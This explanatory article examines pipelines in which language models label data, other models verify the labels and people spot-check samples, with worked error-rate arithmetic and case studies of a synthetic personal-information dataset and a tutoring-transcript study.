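# Language models checking language models' data labels, and what human spot-checks can show

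## How a labelling pipeline with a second model works

A label is a category, value or note that someone attaches to one item of data, such as "spam" on an email, a score on a pupil's essay or "fiscal policy" on a paragraph from a speech. Researchers and companies need labels to train classifiers, test models and count what appears in collections of text too large to read. Until recently, careful labelling was done by trained assistants or by crowd workers, who take small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that labelling large collections by hand is often costly, slow and inconsistent from one person to the next. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, can follow the same written instructions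 for a fraction of a cent per item.

In December 2022, *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) used ChatGPT's predecessor as a labeller. In March 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) reported in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on tweets and news articles, at about a thirtieth of the Mechanical Turk price. Cobbe and colleagues had already trained models to check another model's answers in 2021. In the approach known as "LLM-as-a-judge", a large language model does the grading; for this approach, Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *RE-AD*, cite Zheng and colleagues' *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In July 2024, *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) cited fifteen studies of ChatGPT as a labeller, one of which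 warned that results depend heavily on the dataset and the task.

In newer pipelines, one model, the generator, labels every item. A verifier then judges each label, and people read a small sample of the results. Researchers call this self-verification if the same model does both jobs and cross-verification if a different model does the checking.

### One item through the pipeline

In an example from Fang and colleagues, a student tells a study-planning chatbot that this week's goal is to catch up on geography reading, and researchers want to know how specific that goal is. The researchers begin with instructions, usually called a codebook or rubric, that define the property and each value it can take. Here, a bare intention to prepare for a tutorial scores 0, a goal with some detail but also some vague terms scores 1, and a goal that names exactly what the student will read scores 2.

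The generator reads the conversation and returns a label, usually with a short justification. In one run, the model gave the geography goal a 1 because the student named the materials but gave no page count or timetable. That run used a short prompt without the rubric's definitions. Over ten conversations, the model matched the expert's score three times and scored one point too high seven times. Fang and colleagues attribute at least part of the excess to the prompt, because the model was also giving goals credit for being measurable and actionable, which are different properties from the one being scored. A verifier given the same prompt would have little basis for catching the mistake.

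In the simplest arrangement, the verifier works as a filter. The pipeline in *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (2026), which finds mentions of datasets in research papers, has a model keep or remove each mention and record why. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let the verifier either keep a label or revise it. The revised label is final, so it gets less checking than the label it replaces.

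Other pipelines send rejected items back to the generator. In *Before the Action* (2026), the checking model writes feedback for the generator's next attempt, and this repeats until an attempt passes or a fixed number of rounds is reached. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses models from rival companies, GPT-5.4 to generate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to validate. It allows a limited number of retries and sets aside the items that still fail for inspection. Discarding items lowers coverage, the share of items that end with an accepted label. Regenerating them recovers coverage, but each retry gives a wrong label another chance to pass.

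In the last step, people spot-check a random sample of the finished labels. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025) describes a public-sector system for which experts received three identical copies of a 200-record sample, chosen to represent the different classes, with the model's labels hidden. This is independent verification, because the reviewers label the records themselves. In dependent verification, they see the existing label and decide whether to keep it, which is faster but encourages them to agree. Either method gives an estimate of the error rate, with a margin of error, from a few hundred records.

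### What the verifier has to go on

A verifier may receive only the item and its label, or it may also receive the generator's reasons. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues compared these two setups on forty answers to competition mathematics problems. Three small models judged whether each answer was right. When they had to reply at once, they were correct 55% of the time from the answer alone and 85% with the written justification. When they could reason first, the justification raised accuracy only from 85% to 91%. The nineteen students who judged the same answers did slightly worse with the justification (81%) than without it (84%).

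The 55% figure should be read with care because Zhu and colleagues chose the forty answers so that quick judgements from the answer alone would be wrong on about half of them. The comparison still suggests that reasons help most when a verifier has done little work of its own. In further tests, however, the most accurate generators tended to write the justifications that were least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The loss was mostly on wrong answers, which these generators also justified in well-written prose.

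Some checks need no model. A program can confirm that a score is a whole number from 0 to 2, that a date field contains a date, or that a piece of code runs. The pipeline behind *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) checks the type of each extracted value and, if the check fails, repeats the extraction up to two times. Malreddy and colleagues built a system at Uber to check human labellers' work and tested it on artificial conversations with planted guideline violations. Ordinary code caught every formatting violation and raised no false alarms. For subjective rules, such as keeping a professional tone, a large model caught 88% of the violations, but only 40% of its flags were correct, so the system shows the flags to labellers as suggestions that do not block their work.

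Programs reliably answer questions that seldom decide whether a label is true. For example, a program that checks for a whole number will accept a geography goal wrongly scored 2. Running code is a stronger test because the result does not depend on any model's opinion. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, treats this as the main distinction between verifiers and argues that a second language model is external to the generator but not independent of it, since both can make the same mistakes.

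### How many wrong labels get through

Two rates describe a verifier. The correct-acceptance rate, s, is the share of correct labels that it accepts, also called sensitivity, recall or the true positive rate. The false-acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong labels that it accepts, also called the false positive rate. A perfect verifier has s = 1 and f = 0. A verifier that accepts everything also has s = 1, but its f is 1, so a high s alone does not show that a verifier is good.

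Write θ for the generator's accuracy, the share of its labels that are correct. Out of all items, a share sθ carry a correct label that the verifier accepts, and a share f(1 − θ) carry a wrong label that it accepts. The share of accepted labels that are correct is therefore

sθ / (sθ + f(1 − θ)).

Suppose a generator labels 10,000 items and gets 1,000 wrong, so θ = 0.90, and the verifier has s = 0.95 and f = 0.40.

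| | Label correct | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,550 | 400 | 8,950 |
| Rejected | 450 | 600 | 1,050 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The verifier accepts 8,950 labels, of which 400 are wrong. If the pipeline discards the rest, the residual error rate (the share of labels still wrong after all the automatic checks) falls from 10% to 4.5%. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this rise in accuracy the verifier gain, here about 5.5 percentage points. Discarding the rejected labels leaves 1,050 items without a label, 450 of which had a correct one.

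Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the same formula from Bayes' rule and gives a version that is easier to work out mentally, in which acceptance multiplies the odds that a label is correct by s/f. The odds before checking are 9 to 1, so acceptance multiplies them by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375, and raises them to about 21 to 1.

Lowering f reduces the residual error rate much more than raising s does. Cutting f from 0.40 to 0.20 brings the rate down to 2.3%, while raising s from 0.95 to 1 only brings it down to 4.3%, although coverage improves. People who build pipelines do not always choose verifiers with this in mind. *CodeGraph* (2026), which describes a pipeline for labelling source code, compares candidate verifiers against human judgements and cites their high recall as an advantage because it keeps valid labels from being thrown away. High recall helps coverage, but it is little guide to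 how many wrong labels remain.

Measured values of f can be high. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models as checkers of feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but recognised less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which puts f above 0.75. With s = 0.96 and f = 0.75, 8% of the accepted labels in the 10,000-item dataset would be wrong, only slightly below the original 10%. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, did well on a different task, judging whether numbers in papers written by AI agents could be traced to the evidence. Its recall was 0.97, but 11 of the 102 claims it accepted, about one in nine, were not traceable.

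The formula holds however similar the two models are, provided that s and f were measured on this generator's labels for this kind of item. Rates measured on other generators' labels or other kinds of item may be misleading. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that averaging a model judge's accuracy over all tasks biases forecasts, because judges' accuracy varies with task difficulty. One also can't simply multiply the odds again for a second verifier, because that step in Aksu requires the verifiers' errors to be independent.

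### Correct according to whom

Calculating any of these quantities requires knowing which labels are correct. Pipelines therefore use reference labels, often called gold labels or ground truth, which people, sometimes experts, have assigned to part of the data. Fang and colleagues advise against including these items in the prompt or using them to revise it, since a prompt tuned on the test items will score too well on them. They also warn that reference labels contain mistakes.

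How people make the reference labels matters a good deal. In a study by Ahtisham and colleagues, one author and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled the same 1,881 utterances from online mathematics tutoring. They disagreed on 501, about 27%. An outside reviewer settled those without knowing which label came from the person, and sided with Gemini 53% of the time. The blind review was careful, but nobody rechecked the utterances on which the author and Gemini agreed, so any mistake they shared would stay in the reference labels. Gemini was also one of the three models under test, and a reference that contains so many of its labels probably makes its performance look better than it is.

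Plain agreement with the reference can also deceive when a category is rare. If 5% of items belong to it, a model that never assigns it agrees with the reference 95% of the time and has found nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement two labellers would reach by chance if each kept their own overall share of yes and no answers. For the model that never assigns the category, both are 0.95, so kappa is 0. Two labellers who each say yes half the time and agree on 85% of items have a kappa of 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The threshold for good enough agreement is a convention. On one widely used scale, anything above 0.60 is substantial, but stricter authors ask for 0.80.

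Kappa combines both kinds of mistake into one number, so it does not replace s and f. In *Beyond fabrication*, the verifier that recognised 97% of traceable claims had a kappa of only 0.64 with the human labels on whether claims were traceable, compared with 0.96 between the two human annotators.

People sometimes have good reason to disagree about a label. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates annotation errors, which have invalid causes such as a slip or a misread instruction, from human label variation, where people give the same item different but valid labels. *VariErr NLI* (2024) distinguishes the two by collecting explanations for the labels and having annotators validate them, including their own. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), a study of automatic fact-checking, two people read a model's reasoning on each item and judged whether it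 was correct and whether any point was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and beyond debate, the dataset's label counted as wrong. If both found it plainly incorrect, the model's answer counted as wrong. Most of the remaining cases counted as ambiguous. A further round corrected 65 of their annotations across 106 cases.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, show how much of the apparent error can be debatable. The three doctoral students labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and 13 models labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. In the more clear-cut studies, the models matched the third student's label 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% of the time when they disagreed. The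 students had no training or practice round, so an experienced team would probably set a higher bar for the models. Agreement at the human level also does not prove that either the models or the students are right.

Still, some of the 1,000 "wrong" labels in a dataset of 10,000 may be defensible readings of unclear items, and a verifier makes no error by accepting those. Better instructions can settle such cases, but more checking will not. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. Most of the recent models also improved, but two of the smaller ones got worse, apparently because the longer instructions were harder for them to apply.

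## A seven-stage pipeline for a personal-information dataset

Companies that keep emails, chat logs and support tickets must often find the personal information in them to comply with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They do this with software called a detector, and testing one requires texts in which every name, phone number and diagnosis is already labelled. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such texts and label them at the same time. Their dataset, made at the software company ServiceNow, has 13,427 records in 25 languages. It contains 324,078 labelled pieces of personal information, called entities, or about 24 per record.

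Each label gives the exact words, their position in the text and one of 51 types, such as passport number or religion. It also records whether the text discloses the information about someone, as "Religion: Hindu" does in an employee's file but the word "religion" in a hate speech policy does not. Two more fields record whether the information appears in full, in part or masked, and whether its sensitivity is high, medium or low. Checking one part of a label usually leaves the others untested. The seven stages are planning, generation, position checking, verification, repair, duplicate removal and auditing.

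### Planning and writing the records

The pipeline starts with a program that plans what each record should look like. The plan varies nine properties, including the language, the subject area, the format and how closely the entities cluster together. Covering every combination would take 10,886,400 records, so the program uses a covering array, a design from software testing that puts every pair of values together in at least one record. For example, the plan includes at least one Thai log entry and at least one Thai record about insurance, but it may not include a Thai log entry about insurance. The released dataset still contains 98.2% of the pairs. Later stages removed the records that contained the rest. The plan guards against gaps in coverage, but it is made before any text is generated, so it can't show whether the generator followed it.

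A language model then produces each record in a single call. The prompt contains the plan for that record, 16 rules and ten worked examples. The rules require a passage and a list of its entities, each copied exactly as it appears, with a separate entry for each mention. A full name also needs entries for the given name and the family name. All people and numbers must be fictional, but card and identity numbers must have valid check digits, which are extra digits used to detect typing errors.

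The same call produces the text and the labels, so no second reader has to interpret unclear passages. The model can still leave a city or job title in the passage off its list, or list a hypothetical illness as a real one. One rule requires the model to check its output before returning it. This check is weak, because a model that misunderstood a rule while writing will probably misunderstand it again when checking. Vats and colleagues do not identify the generator in their account of the pipeline, so readers cannot tell how closely it is related to the model that does the later checking.

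### Finding positions, repairing records and removing duplicates

Language models often miscount characters, so the generator gives no positions. Instead, a program searches the passage for each listed string and records where it starts and ends. The search catches any listed entity that is missing from the passage or appears there with different accents or capitalization. It does not check whether the string is personal information, whether its type is right or whether the list is complete. A plain search can also record the wrong position. For example, in "In May, May Chen called", the first match for the given name "May" is the month, and the error goes unnoticed because the text matches exactly.

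GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then repairs flagged records. This is the only stage after generation where a model reads the text for meaning, and it covers only part of the dataset. Vats and colleagues mention repairs to positions and repeated mentions, which suggests that most flags come from structural faults, so a record whose only error is a wrong type may never reach this stage.

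This limits how good the stage can be, whatever the quality of the model. Let q be the share of all wrong labels that sit in flagged records, and let f_v be the share of those that the verifier leaves wrong. Wrong labels in the other records all pass, so the false-acceptance rate of the whole stage is

f = (1 − q) + q·f_v = 1 − q(1 − f_v).

If the pipeline flags half of the wrong labels, f is only 0.5 even with a perfect verifier. Vats and colleagues do not report q, f_v, how many records the pipeline flagged, or how many the model repaired.

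The next program looks for near-copies. It first compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and then measures how many words two texts share in the same order. This removed 44 records. Vats and colleagues cite an average word overlap of 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, as evidence that few near-copies remain. The figure is weak evidence if the average runs over all pairs of records, because about 96% of those pairs would be in different languages and share few words anyway. Removing near-copies also doesn't remove a mistake that the generator repeats in differently worded texts.

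Altogether, 94.0% of the records survived, which implies that the pipeline started with about 14,280 and removed about 860. Only 44 of those removed were near-copies, and most of the others presumably failed structural checks. Vats and colleagues do not break the losses down by language or difficulty, so the dataset may be somewhat easier than planned.

### The release conditions

In the last stage, an auditing program computes six conditions for release, which Vats and colleagues call gates.

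| What the program measures | Threshold | Result | An error that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions that match the text | 100% | Pass | The month "May" marked as a name |
| Records with no entity | At most 0.5% | Pass | A record with one entity listed and five left out |
| Types that belong to the list of 51 | 100% | Pass | A passport number labelled as a tax number |
| Repeated mentions with their own entries | At least 95% | Pass | A person who appears in no entry at all |
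| Full names split into their parts | None given | Fail | A full name missing from the list |
| Records for each type | At least 50 | Pass | Fifty records with the same mistake |

The positions scored perfectly because the pipeline found them with a text search. The dataset was released despite the failed condition. The generator usually split a given name and a surname correctly, but did worse with Russian patronymics, compound surnames and names whose parts have no fixed order. Vats and colleagues tested five detectors on 1,000 of the records, and all of them did poorly on parts of names. Labeling errors may explain some of this, because a detector that splits a name correctly loses points if the label splits it incorrectly.

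None of the six conditions tests whether the disclosure and sensitivity fields are right, although Vats and colleagues say the auditor validates those fields. The conditions also don't test the check digits, which a few lines of code could verify exactly for every card number in the dataset.

### What people found in the finished labels

Two annotators checked 510 entities, ten of each type, against the text with the existing labels in view, a method called dependent verification. They agreed with 99.1% of the types, 99.1% of the positions and more than 99.5% of the disclosure fields. Checking listed entities can't reveal the ones the generator left out, so a separate audit searched 25 whole records, containing 521 entities, for omissions. It put the share of missed entities below 3.3%. At 3.3%, the full dataset would lack about 11,000 labels, and a detector that correctly found one of those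 entities would be scored as raising a false alarm. The audit's 25 records are also a very small sample for a dataset in 25 languages.

Sensitivity was the exception, with 90.5% agreement but a Cohen's kappa of only 0.25. This combination is typical of two reviewers who approve most items and object to different ones. The written rules tie sensitivity mainly to the entity type, so a lookup table could have assigned most of these values. Any remaining disputes would then have been about the rules, and people could settle those disputes once for the whole dataset.

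The 0.9% error rate for types is low, but it is per entity. If the errors fell at random, about one in five records with 24 entities would contain at least one wrong type. That matters to anyone who uses whole records, for instance as training examples.

The human sample also can't show how much the verifier contributed. Suppose the generator got 1% of the types wrong, and the checks let 90% of those errors through and the rest were repaired. The residual error rate would be 0.9%. It would also be 0.9% if the generator got 5% wrong and the checks let 18% of those through. The difference would matter if someone reused the pipeline with a weaker generator. If that generator got 10% of the types wrong, the first set of checks would leave 9% wrong and the second 1.8%. To tell these cases apart, Vats and colleagues would have needed human labels for a sample of records from before the repair stage.

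Vats and colleagues asked three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score up to 500 finished records from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The weighted average was 8.04, and all three models gave sensitivity their lowest scores, in line with the human reviewers. Such scores help locate a weak field, but they do not convert into error rates. For example, GPT-5.2 gave the types an average of 7.71, although people found 99.1% of them correct. Vats and colleagues treat the panel as a diagnostic aid, not as a standard of truth.

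A larger human audit suggests that errors tend to survive in the detailed fields. *ATBench* (2026) is a dataset of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe, with further labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm. After programs and models had filtered the data, five reviewers went through all of it. They changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts, so a spot-check of those verdicts alone would have found almost no errors. But they made 165 corrections to the detailed labels, spread over 129 records, about a quarter of those labelled unsafe.

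### Committees and feedback

Other pipelines rely more on models that judge meaning. *A Strategic Coordination Framework of Small LLMs Matches Large LLMs* (Gao, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses five small models to produce instructions and answers for training other models. For each item, the pipeline picks one model at random as the generator and others as reviewers. It rejects an instruction if any reviewer flags it as unclear. The reviewers then score the answer on correctness, clarity, completeness, relevance, coherence and ethics, and the pipeline computes the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how much the reviewers' scores vary. It rejects an answer if the mean is below 8. Otherwise, it accepts the answer if the standard deviation is at most 1.5, and if the standard deviation is higher, another model reads the reviewers' comments and decides.

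In an example from Gao and colleagues, the task was to add up all the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by both 3 and 5. The generator answered 90, but the correct sum is 315. Two reviewers gave the answer average scores of 9.8 and 9.7, and one of them praised its "clear and correct explanation". A third found the mistake and gave it 4.5. The mean was 8, just enough to pass, but the standard deviation was 2.5, so the item went to the deciding model, which scored it 4.5 and discarded it.

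The spread rule worked here because one reviewer was right. If the third reviewer had made the same mistake as the others, as different models sometimes do, the mean would have been higher and the spread smaller, and the pipeline would have accepted the answer without further review. Averaging also gives correctness only a sixth of the weight, since it is one of six scores. If all the reviewers gave an answer 1 for correctness and 10 for everything else, the answer would pass with a mean of 8.5 and a spread of zero.

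Gao and colleagues judge their pipeline mainly by how well models perform after training on its output, which does not measure the committee's false-acceptance rate. In that test, a single small reviewer was hardly better than none, and the full committee did better than either. They also had a much larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B, score the accepted data, and it gave 12.7% of the items a score of 8 or less.

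Committees of this kind discard what they reject. Discarding can remove much of a dataset and skew what remains. *HumanLLM* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one model to score another's summaries of social media posts and the questions based on them. Its thresholds removed about 30% of the user profiles, 40% of the question-and-answer items and 60% of the scenarios. *ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that filtering alone favours short requests and simple tasks, because difficult items fail more often.

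*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Salesforce pipeline that makes customer-service tasks for training AI agents and returns failed tasks to the generator with an explanation. Each task consists of a customer's request, the correct sequence of actions and the expected answers. Programs check the format, carry out the actions in a simulated shop or airline, and run tests written from the company's policies, which can catch a conflict such as returning and cancelling the same order. Only tasks that pass go to a committee of models, which compares the resulting database changes with the customer's request and decides by majority vote. If a task fails either check, another model summarises the objections for the generator's next attempt. The pipeline allows up to three rounds of feedback for the shop and five for the airline.

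With feedback, 70% of the tasks eventually passed, compared with 28% without it. This is a large gain in coverage, but the pipeline's own checks decided what counted as a pass, so the gain could come from better tasks or from bad tasks having more chances to get through. A later test is more informative. An agent that has not seen the correct actions gets up to three attempts to solve the task by talking to a simulated customer, and the pipeline keeps the conversation only if the database and the answers end up as expected. Tasks with wrong solutions will often fail this test, but so will sound tasks that are too hard for the agent.

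How useful feedback is depends on the kind of check that produced it. In Zeng and colleagues' pipeline, a program can report an unmatched bracket in a particular field, and the generator can fix that error. They found that one or two retries resolved most of the errors that retries could fix. Items that needed more retries often had deeper problems of meaning, and the pipeline discards any that still fail after the third retry.

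### Why program checks and model checks support different claims

When a program confirms that all 324,078 labels use one of the 51 permitted types, the result holds for every label and has no margin of error. It depends only on the code being right, and anyone can run the code again. But it covers only the property that the code computes. In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated seven artificial company databases and reported a near-zero error rate on such checks. Six databases passed every check, and in the largest, 0.2% of the queries failed when run. These results support the claim that the tables fit together and the queries work, but they don't show whether an invented accounting memo makes sense.

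A model can address that sort of question, but its approval is only evidence, whose strength depends on s and f. These rates can differ between kinds of error within one dataset. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested two models on mathematical problems written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The models found most of the faulty problems but also flagged many sound ones. They were much better at spotting a mismatched definition than at noticing that the Lean version had changed the original problem's meaning.

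Programs can test meaning where people have found a way to compute it. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes numerical checks for translations of mathematical statements into formal language. Experts reviewed the flagged statements and found many real defects that a model had missed when it read them. But in one collection, 4 of the 12 flagged statements were false alarms caused by errors in fitting the checker to that project's data. For personal information, code can check whether a card number has a valid check digit, but a reader still has to judge whether a sentence about an illness describes a real patient or a hypothetical one.

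## Tutoring transcripts: three models checking one another's labels

Some labels depend on what a speaker meant to do. A tutor who types "What next?" may be prompting a student to continue, guiding them through planned steps or testing their understanding, and a labeler can't tell which from the words alone. Ahtisham and colleagues used tutoring chats to test whether such labels become more reliable when a language model checks them, and whether the checker should be the model that assigned them or a different one.

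The 30 sessions, all on secondary school mathematics, come from a US nonprofit whose volunteers help students from schools in low-income areas. The codebook has eleven categories of tutor move, and each utterance gets one. Some categories, such as giving praise, have telltale words. Others depend on the tutor's intent. These include prompting (a question that moves the problem forward), probing (asking students to explain their reasoning) and revoicing (restating a student's idea).

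The three models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude that the paper calls "Claude Sonnet Opus 4", which combines the names of two separate Anthropic models. Each model labelled all 1,881 utterances and wrote short justifications. Each then checked its own labels and those of the other two models against the codebook, and either kept or replaced them. When checking another model's label, it also read that model's justification.

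| Condition | Sets of labels | Mean kappa | Increase over no verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 3 | 0.32 | |
| Self-verification | 3 | 0.64 | 100% |
| Cross-verification | 6 | 0.44 | 37% |
| All verified labels | 9 | 0.51 | 58% |

The abstract's headline figure of 58% averages two quite different results. Self-verification doubled agreement with the reference labels, while cross-verification raised it by about a third. In a larger comparison of models as checkers, Lu and colleagues found the opposite, with cross-verification helping more than self-verification.

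Agreement also differed widely between categories, which the averages don't show. Before verification, kappa was above 0.60 for praise and emotional support, between 0.30 and 0.50 for correcting errors and explaining, and often below 0.20 for prompting, revoicing and probing. Self-verification helped most with these last three, but agreement on prompting and revoicing was still moderate at best. Even after checking, a researcher could not rely on the labels to count how often tutors revoice students' ideas.

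The figures for individual models are inconsistent. Ahtisham and colleagues state that all three models averaged above 0.60 after self-verification, with Gemini at 0.77 and GPT at 0.73. But if the mean of the three is 0.64, Claude's average must be about 0.42. Either one of these numbers is wrong or the averages were computed in different ways.

### Which model checks which

Cross-verification lowered agreement for some pairs of models and raised it for others. Swapping the verifier and the generator could change the result. The written results are not consistent about every pair.

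| Verifier | Generator | Reported effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Claude | Higher, especially for explaining and probing |
| Claude | Gemini | Often lower |
| GPT | Gemini | Often lower |
| Claude | GPT | Lower in two passages, higher in another |
| GPT | Claude | None described |
| Gemini | GPT | None described |

Claude checking GPT therefore can't be counted as either a good or a bad pair. In the three pairs with a consistent description, agreement rose when Gemini checked another model and fell when another model checked Gemini. Ahtisham and colleagues attribute the differences between pairs to how strictly each verifier judges and how it interprets the codebook. Gemini may have been the best judge of these chats. But Gemini also helped to make the reference labels, and the same pattern would appear if those labels were skewed towards its interpretation of the codebook.

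### Reference labels that include Gemini's

One author and Gemini labelled 501 utterances differently. For each of these, a reviewer chose between the two labels without knowing their source. The paper calls this reviewer external but lists them as its third author. The reviewer could only pick one of the two labels, so if both were wrong, a wrong label went into the reference.

The other 1,380 labels were included without being checked. Suppose the author and Gemini both labelled an utterance as prompting when it was really scaffolding, which means breaking a task into ordered steps. If GPT corrects Gemini's label to scaffolding, the correction counts as a mistake, and if Gemini changes Claude's correct label to prompting, the change counts as an improvement.

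Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a third test only where the two disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), advises against estimating accuracy from results corrected this way. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by resolving only the disagreements, even if the third test is a true reference standard, because the first two tests can agree and both be wrong. It asks researchers to recheck at least some of the agreed cases. It also warns that if the reference procedure includes the new test, the results will probably overstate how well the two agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a systematic review, notes that experts usually advise against discrepant resolution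 because its estimates are biased.

The medical study *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) handled disagreements more cautiously. It compared a new test for respiratory infections with an established one and ran a third test on the 86 results that differed. The third test agreed with the new one 55 times, but the study did not reclassify any results because it had retested only the disagreements.

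In the tutoring study, a blind recheck of 200 of the 1,380 agreed utterances would have taken less than half the work the reviewer had already done. Ten clear mistakes in that sample would have suggested about 69 in the full set.

Ahtisham and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour the models, but say they have no evidence of such a bias because Gemini did not substantially outperform the others as an annotator. This seems right before verification, when no model was consistently ahead. After self-verification, Gemini had the highest reported mean, but it led GPT by only 0.04. These figures count against a large advantage for Gemini alone, but they don't rule out a smaller one, because nobody knows how Gemini would have scored or ranked against labels made only by people.

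The reply also assumes that a reference built with Gemini's labels would help only Gemini. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama on 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination in New York. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a category's cases that a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Llama scored 0.44 against labels that people had made without help and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The two models' labels were more like each other than like the people's, so using one model's labels as the reference raised the other's score. The effect in the tutoring study is probably smaller, because a person labelled every utterance too. Still, a reference that is closer to how language models in general label could raise all three models' scores without putting Gemini ahead.

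The reviewer sided with Gemini in about 267 of the 501 disagreements, so the reference matches Gemini's labels at that stage for about 1,647 utterances, or 88%. With eleven categories, that would normally mean an overall kappa above 0.8. Yet the three models' mean kappa in the experiment was only 0.32 before verification, and Gemini did not stand out. Averaging over categories could explain part of the gap, since a few rare, difficult categories can pull the mean down. Otherwise, Gemini must have labelled the same utterances quite differently the second time, perhaps because the prompt changed. In that case, its weak first pass in the experiment is little evidence about whether the reference favours it, and part of its later rise to 0.77 may be a return to its earlier labels.

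### What a second pass does besides finding errors

The second prompt told the model to compare its label with the definitions and examples in the codebook, and the model also had more room to reason before settling on a label. Either could have improved its labels even if it had never seen its first answer, so the rise from 0.32 to 0.64 may not come entirely from models catching their own mistakes.

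A control condition could separate these effects. The model would receive the same second prompt, with the same codebook and the same request for reasons, but with its first label hidden, and would label the utterance afresh. If κ₁ is the agreement after the first pass, κ₂ the agreement after self-verification and κ_c the agreement in the control condition, then

κ₂ − κ₁ = (κ_c − κ₁) + (κ₂ − κ_c).

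The first bracket is the gain from applying the codebook again, and the second is the gain from examining the earlier label. If the control condition had reached 0.60, for example, applying the codebook again would account for 0.28 of the total gain of 0.32, and a better first prompt might have achieved most of that gain at half the cost.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of control on other tasks. Five models answered each set of questions a second time, either with or without their first answer in view, and the researchers repeated the comparison ten times. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task, seeing the first answer brought no significant improvement. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about the order of events, where accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.8%. This improvement appears in the paper's table, although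 Tao and colleagues write that no combination improved significantly.

On the most subjective task, rating film reviews from 1 to 10, seeing the first answer made all five models less accurate. Part of the drop came from the prompt, which presented that answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. A more neutral prompt reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

Tao and colleagues also separated noticing an error from correcting it. On a multiple-choice mathematics task, models changed their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they could detect errors to some extent. Their accuracy hardly changed, because the new answers were often wrong too. Even when told which answers were wrong, the models found the right one only 17% to 41% of the time, while a random choice among the other three options would be right 33% of the time. A verifier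 that replaces labels, as in the tutoring study, has to correct errors as well as notice them, which a verifier that only flags labels does not.

*Optimizing LLM Annotation of Classroom Discourse through Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and Kizilcec, 2026), a follow-up on classroom teaching, avoids the problem with the reference labels. It tested six models on 800 teacher utterances that expert educators had labelled, with a kappa above 0.90 for agreement between the experts. Three of the models were built to reason at length before answering and three were not. Averaged over the seven categories in the paper's table, self-verification raised F1 from 0.42 to 0.50 for the models without extended reasoning, but only from 0.48 to 0.50 for the reasoning models. About three quarters of the reasoning models' gain came from one category, and their average gain in the other six was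 0.01 or less.

After checking their own labels, the models without extended reasoning scored within about 0.01 of the reasoning models' first pass in those six categories. This suggests that the check mainly gave them the deliberation that the reasoning models had already done. However, the two groups consist of different models, so other differences between them may affect the comparison. The gain of 0.08 is much smaller than the doubling of kappa in the tutoring study. F1 and kappa are close for rare categories, so the difference in measures probably explains little of this gap. The different categories, models and transcripts may explain more, as may the use of a reference that contains no model's labels.

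Extra deliberation can't fully explain the tutoring results. Each model was the verifier in one of the three self-verification conditions and two of the six cross-verification conditions, so each had the same weight in both averages. If the verifiers had ignored the existing label and applied the codebook again, the two averages should have been about equal, but they were 0.64 for self-verification and 0.44 for cross-verification. Either it mattered whose label and reasons the verifier read, or the instructions for the two kinds of check differed in some important way.

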